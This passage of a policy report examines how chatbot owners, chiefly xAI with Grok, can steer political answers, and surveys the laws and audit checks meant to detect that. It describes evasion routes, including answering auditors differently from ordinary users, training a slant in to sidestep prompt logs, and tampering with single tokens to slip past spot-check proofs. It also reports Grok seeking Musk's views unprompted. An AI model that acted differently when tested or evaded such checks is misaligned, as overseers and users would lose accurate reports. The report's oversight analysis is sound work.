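Instruction tuning on example answers had the largest effect. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, 72% of the relevant answers took no side. Training the smaller Llama model on it raised neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. In Alpaca, a set of artificial exercises, 67% of the answers on the topics were supportive. Training on it left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a company that replaced one with the other could change its chatbot's politics while trying only to make it more useful.

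The next stage, training on people's preferences, usually changed much less. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mostly in style or length. Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they rewarded the supporting answers, one common training method raised support for immigration by 53 points. When they rewarded the opposing answers, the same method moved the model only partway, because earlier training had left it unlikely to give such answers. Another method, which penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, had almost no effect in either direction.

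An owner who wanted to steer a chatbot at this stage would therefore probably have to train it on pairs of answers with opposing politics, consistently preferring the same side. Outsiders can't recognise such training from the chatbot's answers alone, but someone who could read the training data would have a fair chance. These experiments used models with no more than eight billion parameters, and larger companies may train in other ways.

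### Evidence that an owner meant it

Outsiders can compare the dates of an owner's complaints with the dates of edits to the prompt. In July 2025 xAI told Grok to presume that opinions in the media were biased, after Musk had complained that it parroted the media. How much such timing shows depends on how often the company edits its prompt. If edits come at random, on average every $d$ days, the chance of at least one in the week after a complaint is

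$$P = 1 - e^{-7/d}$$

If a company edits its prompt every five days on average, there is a 75% chance that it will make an edit in the week after its owner complains, even if the complaint has no effect. For a company that edits twice a year, the chance is about 4%. Suppose an owner who intended to act would certainly do so within that week. An edit that week then multiplies the odds that the complaint and the edit are connected by only 1.3 for the first company, but by about 26 for the second. xAI changed Grok's prompt several times that July, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Musk's complaint led to the edit. The close match between his complaint and the new wording is much better evidence.

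An owner's promise made before the change is even better evidence of intent. Musk said he would "fix" Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization, and the answer then changed. Outsiders therefore know who wanted the change, though not how the company made it. They know that the "white genocide" replies in May 2025 followed an edit to the prompt, but not who wanted that edit.

An owner's motive is weak evidence of what caused a shift or whether the owner intended it. Bot Mutiny notes that Musk gave more than $445 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms, and that TechCrunch offered no evidence that donations had shaped either model's answers. Musk's politics are a reason to examine Grok closely, but an auditor can't use them to tell a deliberate change from an unplanned one that happened to suit him.

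How a company responds after learning of a lean can also help an auditor judge intent. xAI acted within days to stop the searches for Musk's views, which supports its claim that it hadn't wanted them. A company that leaves a well-documented lean in place through several releases has probably chosen to tolerate it, though it may have tried to remove it and failed.

Internal documents could reveal much about cause and intent that an auditor cannot determine from the chatbot's answers. xAI's guidance to its data annotators, the people who write and rate example answers, would be especially useful. An instruction to prefer conservative answers on immigration would show a political aim, while an instruction to mark down unsupported claims would not, even if the model moved right as a result. Results from the company's own political tests would show whether it knew about a shift before release.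 An edit log would show who changed a prompt and who approved it, but not what people said in meetings beforehand.

Testimony can fill that gap. The engineer who made an edit can say who asked for it, and colleagues questioned separately can confirm or contradict the account. Babuschkin, an executive of the company under suspicion, said in a public post that a new employee had acted without permission in February 2025. His statement would be stronger evidence if the employee had said the same under oath and the log matched. Even then, an employee can act without orders because they expect the owner to be pleased, so investigators would also need to ask what the staff believed Musk wanted.

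## What do existing rules require of owners?

No general rule in the United States or the European Union forbids owners from tuning a public chatbot toward their own political views. American rules require neutrality only from chatbots that federal agencies buy. European rules require some companies to give their system prompts to a regulator, but not to the public.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Prompts and political slant | What an outsider gets |
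|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing rules | Agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Neutral answers; agencies may ask about prompts | Almost nothing |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Makers of the most advanced models | System prompts go to the EU's AI Office | Nothing directly |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms, including X | Risks to elections and public debate | Public data, risk reports, perhaps internal data |
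| China's Interim Measures | Chatbots open to the public in mainland China | The state's political line | A published statement of that line |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Large AI developers | Not covered | Safety documents |
| US consumer law | Companies selling to the public | False claims about neutrality | A place to complain |

### Executive Order 14319 and memo M-26-04

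President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order.

The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asked for them or the judgements are "readily accessible to the end user". The order gave DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma. OMB left this example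 out, which makes the rule's wording more even-handed.

For every purchase, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. A longer, optional list includes system prompts, the results of the vendor's own bias tests and any changes a reseller has made. OMB suggests that chatbots open to the public may need this extra scrutiny. The memo bans no particular model, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out. It exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licences, and it lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

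These rules don't apply to the versions of Grok or ChatGPT that the public uses. A company could sell the government a neutral version and leave its consumer app slanted. That would be easy, since the New York Times found in 2025 that a business version of Grok without the public prompt gave much more neutral answers.

Another weakness is that the agency that buys the model also enforces the principles. If someone in the administration told America.gov, the government chatbot that runs on Gemini and Grok, to stop saying who won the 2020 election, that would fit poorly with the truth-seeking principle, though a refusal is not strictly an untruth. But the agency would have little reason to act against an instruction from its own administration, and a member of the public could at most use the vendor's feedback form.

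### How agencies apply the principles

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a clause for new contracts. Under this clause, the chatbot's answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor has to test for bias, recheck compliance every year and fix any problems at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

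The Energy Department's clause is stricter than the executive order because it bans favouring a party even unintentionally. GPT's preference for Democrats in Convovo's midterm test was probably unintended, so the order's ban on intentional judgements wouldn't cover it. The clause probably would cover the same behaviour in a chatbot supplied under the contract.

The clause is weaker on system prompts. The contractor must provide, on request, information "sufficient to describe" the prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour, so a summary might be enough. The contractor must also give advance notice of changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies and content moderation that are likely to affect neutrality, but the list does not include prompt edits. A vendor that added a line like Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore certain sources could argue that it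 did not have to report the change.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts used across the government, has drafted its own clause. The June 2026 draft would forbid contractors to intentionally embed partisan judgements through "system prompts, or other configuration methods", as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, note that the clause would apply to companies that configure a model for an agency as well as the company that trained it. Contractors would have seven days to report any change they find has materially increased bias. This covers prompt edits but relies on contractors to recognise and admit the bias.

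The draft also lets the government run its own bias tests without revealing the questions or the method. Secrecy stops a company from training its model to pass the specific questions, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the government's idea of neutrality is slanted. The June draft at least requires the government to give a contractor its reasons for ending a contract over bias, a protection the March version lacked, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

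Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft, and its neutrality rules were one of the complaints (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the clause at the start of October, before formal rulemaking, with some of the changes commenters had requested (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

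Outsiders get very little from these contracts. Under the March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the government would keep a contractor's confidential documents secret unless a law required their release. Freedom-of-information law might sometimes require it, but that law exempts confidential business information. The draft also counted any system prompt the government submitted as government data, which the contractor could use only to perform the contract. A contractor therefore could not have published a slanted instruction it received from an agency.

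### Could an openly declared slant comply?

Suppose a vendor offers an agency a housing chatbot that displays this notice: "This assistant gives particular weight to the rights of property owners." The slant is deliberate, but every user can read about it.

The executive order arguably allows a chatbot with a disclosed political slant. Its ban on building in partisan judgements has an exception for judgements that users can readily see. Another part of the order describes the neutrality principle as a duty to be transparent about ideological judgements, which a vendor can meet by disclosing its system prompt. On this reading, the order targets hidden slants. Against this reading, the principle also calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools", with no exception attached to those words, and a chatbot with a disclosed bias is still biased. The first reading seems better, because the second leaves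 the exception with almost no effect. Even if the order allows a slanted chatbot, agencies don't have to buy it.

It is less clear what counts as "readily accessible". A notice on the screen surely does, but it is doubtful that a file on GitHub does, since few users would find it. GitHub is where xAI published its July 2025 instruction telling Grok to presume media bias. Publishing the prompt also doesn't disclose a preference that comes from training, because no sentence in the prompt states it. The vendor would have to know about the slant and describe it.

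The contracts are stricter than the order. The Department of Energy repeats the order's disclosure exception when it defines the principles, but the clause that binds the contractor requires neutral answers by default. The property-owner chatbot would violate that clause unless the user had asked for that perspective. GSA's March draft dropped the exception, and the passage that Venable quotes from the June draft doesn't restore it. A vendor should check the clause in its own contract before relying on the order's exception.

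Some evidence suggests that disclosure helps, but in the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr it removed only about half of a chatbot's persuasive effect. That supports the Energy Department's stricter approach for a service that citizens may have to use.

The government can make such demands more easily as a buyer than as a regulator. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that the First Amendment bars the government from correcting the political balance of private platforms' speech to suit its own view of fairness. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as its owner's speech. If they decide that the answers do count, they would probably strike down a law requiring Grok to give the public politically neutral answers.

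### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The code's Safety and Security chapter has the most explicit rule on system prompts. Companies that sign the chapter must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The report must include the system prompt and state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse.

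That chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations has it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also limits the chapter to models "and not AI systems". This is awkward because a system prompt belongs to the deployed system. One model can run under several prompts, but the Code refers only to "the system prompt".

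Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that a company must submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model, including its apps and API. One reason is that the Code requires companies to consider the software around a model when they assess its risks. Another is that a single prompt can mislead. Grok 4's chat prompt told it to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain loaded political questions, but its API prompt did not. A regulator who saw only the chat prompt would have had the wrong idea of what businesses using the API were getting. Chan's reading is sensible, but it is one researcher's interpretation and does not bind the AI Office. It also leaves out prompts written by other businesses that build on the model.

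Chan also reads the Code as requiring the submitted prompts to match those in use. The AI Office could ask the company to confirm this, compare the files with leaked prompts, or request records of how the company prevents unauthorised edits. Requesting those records would have been useful in May 2025, when xAI blamed the "white genocide" replies on an edit by someone it never named.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the Code's request for system prompts. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that don't sign lose some legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), but the AI Act still applies to them. Chan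 notes that the Commission expects them to show how their own measures compare with the Code's.

These requirements concern systemic risk, and an ordinary political lean may not qualify. The Code lists harmful manipulation of large populations among the risks that companies must assess. A hidden campaign to change votes could count as such manipulation, but a mild preference for one side's arguments on rent control almost certainly wouldn't.

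### Does EU enforcement reach a chatbot inside a social network?

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model or order its withdrawal, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and this includes Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Grok 4.7 is newer, but the Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle. If SpaceXAI built Grok 4.7 on Grok 4's pre-training, it might claim the later deadline for both.

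These powers belong to the Commission. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but a university researcher or a newspaper can't use the Act to demand Grok's prompts. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. This disclosure is unlikely to protect anyone from steering, since a similar label made no difference in the British experiment.

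The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives outsiders more information. It places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission has designated X as one of them. X must assess the risks its service creates for elections and public debate, and publish the assessment along with an independent auditor's report. According to the AI Act's recitals, these duties also cover AI models embedded in such platforms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its service. Sexualised fake images prompted the investigation, but the same duty covers risks to elections.

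One way researchers can use the law is to ask for data that is already public on the platform, which should include the replies Grok posts in public threads. With a few years of those replies, an auditor could look for shifts without having recorded anything in advance. But in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be studying a risk covered by the law. A researcher could ask for dated copies of the prompt behind Grok's account on X and the log of edits. The law doesn't mention system prompts, so this would be a test case. X could object that the text is a trade secret or that a different part of Musk's business holds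 it.

Even a successful request would cover only Grok on X. These duties do not apply to the separate Grok app and website, which are not part of the social network, or to other chatbots such as Claude, unless the Commission designates them too. The law is therefore most useful for the version of Grok whose answers are already the most public.

### China's political line

In China the state decides which political positions a chatbot may take. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services open to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms national unity. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

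A technical standard from February 2024 turned this into a test. A chatbot had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a second set that it was supposed to answer. The second set included questions about China's political system, so a company couldn't pass by refusing everything political. A Chinese chatbot's refusal to discuss a subject may be weak evidence of its owner's views. Outsiders can read the rules to learn which direction of steering to expect, but they can't see a company's filings or the instructions it wrote to comply.

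### American state laws, consumer law and pending bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines that as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that favours one party falls far below the threshold. The law's whistleblower protections have similar limits and would not cover an engineer who reported an order to slant Grok's answers.

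New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concerns severe harm. Illinois has passed a similar law that adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those auditors will examine how companies manage dangerous models and are not required to look at politics. The main proposals in Congress have the same focus. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would set up a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. One of the three would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might come across a slanted prompt, but their job would not include looking for one.

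Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive customers about something that matters to them. A slant is not deceptive in itself, so a case would need a false claim by the company about it. Musk's description of Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" is probably too vague to support one. OpenAI's promise never to use system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity" is much more specific, and a leaked prompt that broke it would be good evidence. A company that published one prompt as the real one while knowingly running another would also risk a case. Unfortunately, this means a company is safer if it promises nothing about neutrality.

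New York's attorney general set up a unit in November 2026 to enforce the RAISE Act and give technical help to the office's other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring. That could make it more practical to bring a consumer case about a chatbot. But the officials who bring such cases are politicians too. In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism. Bailey treated an answer to a question of opinion as possible consumer fraud. Used that way, the law becomes another means of steering chatbots toward the views of whoever holds the office.

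### Can rules about wording control behaviour?

The American and European rules both treat a system prompt as something a regulator can read to learn how a chatbot will behave. In their June 2026 review, Neumann and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the model may not reliably follow the prompt as a person would understand it. They warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a company submits a carefully worded prompt and everyone assumes that the chatbot follows it.

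They object that OMB's memo mentions system prompts in several places but not in its list of evaluations, so an agency could read a prompt without testing its effect. They also object that the EU Code doesn't require companies to keep dated versions of a prompt, log the changes or repeat their tests after an edit. A prompt can change overnight, as Grok's did several times in July 2025, and the regulator's copy would be out of date.

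The best reply is that a prompt is also evidence of what the owner wanted. The executive order forbids *intentional* partisan judgements, and a sentence in the prompt can sometimes prove intent, which tests of a chatbot's answers rarely can. Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would have been strong evidence of intent even if Grok had disobeyed it. Prompts also affect behaviour, as Neumann and colleagues accept, and Kröger and Barkett's test detected nearly all the altered prompts from the answers alone.

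The rules also rely less on the wording of prompts than the criticism suggests. OMB's optional list includes the results of political bias tests on pairs of matched questions, and the Energy Department makes testing a condition of its contracts. Under the Code, the teams who evaluate the model receive the prompt, so they can compare the model's behaviour with its instructions. Neumann and colleagues criticise both the Code and the American rules, but acknowledge that the Code ties prompts to evaluation more directly.

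The reply works only for prompts that contain a slanted instruction. Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions although nothing in its prompt told it to, and a regulator who had read only the prompt would have found no fault. The lack of a partisan line is therefore weak evidence in a company's favour, even though finding one is strong evidence against it. The executive order is wrong to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, because those whose prompts reveal the least may have steered their models in training.

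Singapore's draft testing guide of June 2025 recommends a more direct approach, measuring how a system prompt changes what an application does. The guide is one of eight policy documents on system prompts that the review found. It applies this test to leaks of private data and excessive filtering, but the same test would work for political answers.

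## What further checks could constrain an owner?

Most proposals for constraining an owner would make steering easier to discover but leave the owner free to do it. The Grok cases of 2025 are a good test, because some of these proposals could have revealed important facts that outsiders still don't know.

| Proposal | What it could have added in Grok's case | How an owner could evade it | Main cost |
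|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of every prompt change | The start date of the February edit and the wording of the May one | Steer through training, search or filters | Some help to people attacking the chatbot |
| Proof that the published prompt is in use | An alarm as soon as unpublished text took effect on 7 July | Train the slant into the model | Heavy computing |
| Access to retired models | New tests of Grok 3 after May 2026 | Supply an altered copy | Computers to run old models |
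| Protected access for auditors | Large tests of the version X users met | Recognise auditors and answer them differently | Small, apart from some lost secrecy |
| Standing survey | A date for the April change in answers about misinformation | Train on the questions | Keeping the survey body independent |
| Protection for employees | Perhaps who wanted the February and May edits | Tell very few people | Investigating mistaken reports |

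### A dated log of every prompt change

A useful log would record the exact wording of each change to any text the company adds to a conversation, and when the change took effect. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) shows how much even xAI's imperfect repository can reveal. On 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts, xAI deleted the line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a line saying Grok's response "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated. Someone who compared only the prompts of 7 and 12 July would have found a change of wording and missed that xAI had withdrawn the instruction for three days.

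A log of system prompt changes would have to update automatically, because the person who bypassed xAI's review in May 2025 could presumably also have left the change out of a manual log.

Each change to a prompt also needs its own entry in the log. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that X published for choosing the posts in users' timelines. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines in a single change, so outsiders can't date the individual edits. Bekavac and Mayer also found 13 places where the code depends on something X did not release, along with old code that the current system never runs. A prompt log could have the same faults.

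AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that nobody could add a line like Grok's May instruction to a public prompt without everyone knowing. The group, which forecasts AI development, concedes that an owner with a long-term plan could train the slant into the model instead. Musk announced a plan of this kind in June 2025. Axios reported that he wanted to retrain on corrected data because existing models contained "far too much garbage", and that he asked the public for "divisive facts". Some of the suggestions he received involved Holocaust denial.

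AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the document that sets out the values they train a model to follow, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec. This would help, but outsiders would still have to trust that the training matched the document.

A log costs little to run, and the main objection to it is that a prompt may contain details that help people misuse the chatbot. AI Futures Project would let companies black out such passages if they explain why and outside experts confirm that nothing else is hidden there. An instruction about which newspapers to trust would rarely qualify for redaction.

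### Proof that the published prompt is the one in use

The simplest check is to count tokens. *AgentProv* (2026) reports a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models. The scan found that 44% did not match the model's official template, and some of these had added a hidden system prompt. But an owner could evade a count by swapping one sentence for another with the same number of tokens.

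A company could also sign each answer cryptographically. The signature would show who issued the answer and whether anyone altered it in transit. However, *AEX* (2026), a proposal for such signatures, states that they do not prove there are no hidden prompts.

Companies can use secure hardware to prove more about what they run. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses one to show that a public safety program checked an answer, while the rest of the system stays private. A company could probably use the same method to show that its chatbot ran with a public system prompt. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit itself inside such hardware, so that users can check that they are talking to the audited model. This would prevent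 an owner from showing auditors a neutral model and giving the public a slanted one.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that secure hardware requires users to trust the chip maker and doesn't cover some of the chips AI companies use. Song proposes a mathematical check instead. The company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to particular weights, a particular prompt and a rule for drawing tokens. After each answer, it records the computation, and the scheme picks parts of that record at random. The company then proves that those parts fit the fingerprint, without revealing the weights or the prompt.

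For outsiders to detect steering, the company would also have to reveal the prompt behind the fingerprint. Had xAI done this, it could not have produced a valid proof for Grok's replies during the 16 hours in July 2025 when the bot ran on unpublished instructions. If the prompt and the weights had separate fingerprints, outsiders could also have tested xAI's claim in April 2025 that the prompt had not changed.

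Song's scheme blocks a swapped prompt directly, but it only spot-checks the choice of tokens. If a share $\sigma$ of the tokens breaks the rule and the scheme checks $k$ of them, the chance of catching the company is

$$P = 1 - (1-\sigma)^k$$

An owner could force one token in a 300-token answer, changing "No" to "Yes", and let the model write the rest to match. With 105 checks, the chance of catching this is only about 30%, and the company can discard a failed proof and try again. Song acknowledges that the scheme is not guaranteed to catch such small tampering.

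Generating proofs also takes a lot of computation. Proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, and the leading chatbots use far larger models. Checking a proof takes about a hundredth of a second on an ordinary computer. A company could prove only a sample of its answers, provided that outsiders chose the sample after users had received the answers. Until such proofs are practical, an inspector with access to the company's servers could compare the published text with the text the model receives.

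### Retired models and access for auditors

Outsiders have been unable to run new tests on Grok 3 since xAI switched it off in May 2026. A rule could require companies to keep each release available to researchers for several years. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies keep old versions of their safety frameworks for at least five years, and the same period would be reasonable for prompts and weights.

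Storing the weights of a trillion-parameter model, about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, costs tens of dollars a month. Running the model is expensive, so a company might offer it only for a few weeks a year or when an auditor applies. The company could evade the rule by supplying an altered copy, but a fingerprint published while the model was in use would let auditors detect the substitution.

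Auditors also need to be able to test current systems under the same conditions as users. An audit channel that applied the consumer app's prompt, search and filters would answer most of OpenAI's objection to Convovo's midterm test. Some questions also require the company's internal records, which outsiders rarely get to see. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code directly.

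Legal protection matters because a company can close an auditor's account or sue. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts for its research. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, but a small research group might abandon a study rather than face such a suit. A safe harbour would stop companies from punishing auditors for good-faith tests that respect users' privacy.

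An owner could evade the access rule by giving registered auditors more neutral answers than everyone else. Volkswagen similarly built diesel cars that reduced their emissions only when they detected a test. Auditors should therefore repeat part of each audit through ordinary accounts and check whether the answers differ by more than chance.

### A standing survey by an independent body

Timoneda notes that the politics of AI chatbots are currently subject to "no external check". An independent body could put the same political questions to every major chatbot throughout the year, whether or not anyone suspected a change. It could adopt the scripted conversations Timoneda has already designed. The main study used 7,500 of them across six systems. The scripted users make small talk before asking anything political, so a company would find the survey harder to recognise than a list of poll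 questions.

In April 2025 a standing survey could have dated the change in Grok's answers about misinformation and shown whether related answers moved too. It might have missed the July instructions, because a short survey run once a week at a random time has about a 10% chance of falling within a given 16-hour period. A daily survey has a 67% chance. The body would therefore need a small daily test as well as a longer weekly one.

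The body should keep some of its questions private and publish them once it stops using them. The queries would cost little, but keeping the body independent would be harder. A government that appointed its members could influence the choice of questions, and a company that funded it could threaten to withdraw the money. A fixed levy on all large developers, regardless of their results, would reduce the risk of pressure from funders.

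### Protection for employees who report steering

Outsiders never established who wanted the February and May edits to Grok's prompt, but an employee might have been able to tell them. AI Futures Project supports whistleblower protection like that proposed by Senator Chuck Grassley, with rewards for people who come forward. It argues that a company would face at least securities fraud charges if it published one set of rules and secretly trained its model on another.

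That deterrent depends on a duty to publish the prompts, or at least a public promise to do so. If an owner may legally slant a chatbot in secret, an engineer may have no violation to report. A law could solve this by protecting people who report false or incomplete prompt disclosures. Anthropic's proposal would protect people from retaliation only when they raise concerns about safety frameworks, so it would not clearly cover an engineer who reports being told to slant answers about taxes.

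An owner could evade such a law by giving the order in person to one loyal employee. Investigating mistaken or malicious reports would also cost money, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets. Letting employees report to a regulator before they go to the press would limit the risk to trade secrets.

### What xAI promised in May 2025

After the "white genocide" replies, xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review of prompt edits. According to Engadget, the company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to add checks so that no employee could edit a prompt without review. It also promised that a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

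Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages for 16 hours. Either the monitoring team wasn't fully in place or it was too slow to act. xAI blamed old instructions that had come back by mistake, so a review of new edits might not have helped. Willison called the manual process for updating the public repository "clearly not adequate for the job".

In April 2026, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the prompts for its chat systems. xAI's repository was still public then, so Willison may no longer have regarded it as a reliable record.

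### Who could refuse an order from the owner?

A review of edits can stop an employee who acts alone, but not an owner who can overrule the reviewer. In early July, xAI edited Grok's system prompt to make it assume media bias, in line with Musk's complaints. Nothing suggests that the edit broke the company's procedures, and it might well have passed a stricter review.

Musk runs SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, and he has long held most of SpaceX's shareholder votes. An engineer at SpaceXAI could refuse to slant Grok, and a director could support the engineer, but Musk would be in a strong position to replace them both.

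Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to be independent of investors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect most of its board.

A chief executive of Anthropic who ordered a partisan slant could face a board majority that founders and investors did not choose. This is a stronger check than any comparable one at SpaceXAI, but it works only if the directors learn of the slant and object to it. If the founders, trustees and staff shared a political view, the structure would not stop them from building it into Claude.

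Musk has suggested that rival companies could check one another. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) reports that he wants the leading companies to talk every few weeks about safety and security. Rivals have the expertise to find a slant and a commercial reason to expose it. But Musk's proposal doesn't mention politics, and a company could change its prompt the day after a review.

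### Is a chatbot's slant protected speech?

An American law against slanted chatbots would probably conflict with the First Amendment. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, bases this view on two rights. The first is the public's right to receive information from any source, which the Supreme Court protected in 1965 when it struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The second is the right to editorial control, which the court recognised for social media platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The paper argues that a company that chooses training data and writes guardrails is like a newspaper editor.

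Courts have not resolved whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal court said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and the parties later settled. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many outputs deserve protection.

Barthold criticises that court and Justice Amy Coney Barrett for suggesting that protection depends on a human's expressive choice in the output. When an owner tells a chatbot to favour property owners, a person has chosen the message, so a court using this test might protect that slant. The same court might let the government regulate a slant that arose by accident in training, because nobody chose it.

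Forcing a company to publish information also regulates its speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts apply one of three tests to such requirements.

| Test | When it applies | What the law has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | A compelling interest and narrow tailoring; laws rarely survive |
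| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest and no undue burden; most laws survive |

xAI is already contesting a disclosure law. It sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but applied the *Central Hudson* test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI appealed. In July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argued for a more relaxed test, on the ground that the public needs accurate information about these products.

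Whether a prompt law survives in court could depend on its wording. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation, but suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. A law requiring a company to assess its own political bias would be harder to defend than one requiring it to publish its system prompt word for word, because the prompt already exists, while the assessment would be an opinion on a contested subject. Even a publication requirement could fail if a court decided that a prompt about abortion or race was too controversial for the relaxed test.

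### Who would define neutrality?

If a government can punish chatbots for bias, it also gets to decide what counts as bias. The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that without constitutional protection for chatbots' output, the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information they provide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a lawyer's example of a rule that chatbots may only say things that recognise two genders. Barthold says conservatives and liberals both have reason to fear how their opponents would use such rules.

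Others object that no neutral position exists, and the conflicting results of political tests support this objection. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* asks whether a neutrality rule would require developers to mention certain terms to the model or to avoid them. A regulator would have to answer many such questions, and each answer could favour one side.

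Both are good objections to a ban on slanted answers, but much weaker ones to a log or a survey. A survey body could report that Grok had moved ten points to the right without saying where it ought to be. Choosing the questions would still involve judgement, so the body should let critics examine its method and run their own versions of the survey.

Officials could abuse disclosure too, by demanding prompts only from companies whose politics they disliked. A law would be safer if it required every large developer to release its prompts directly to the public.

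### Can users choose another chatbot?

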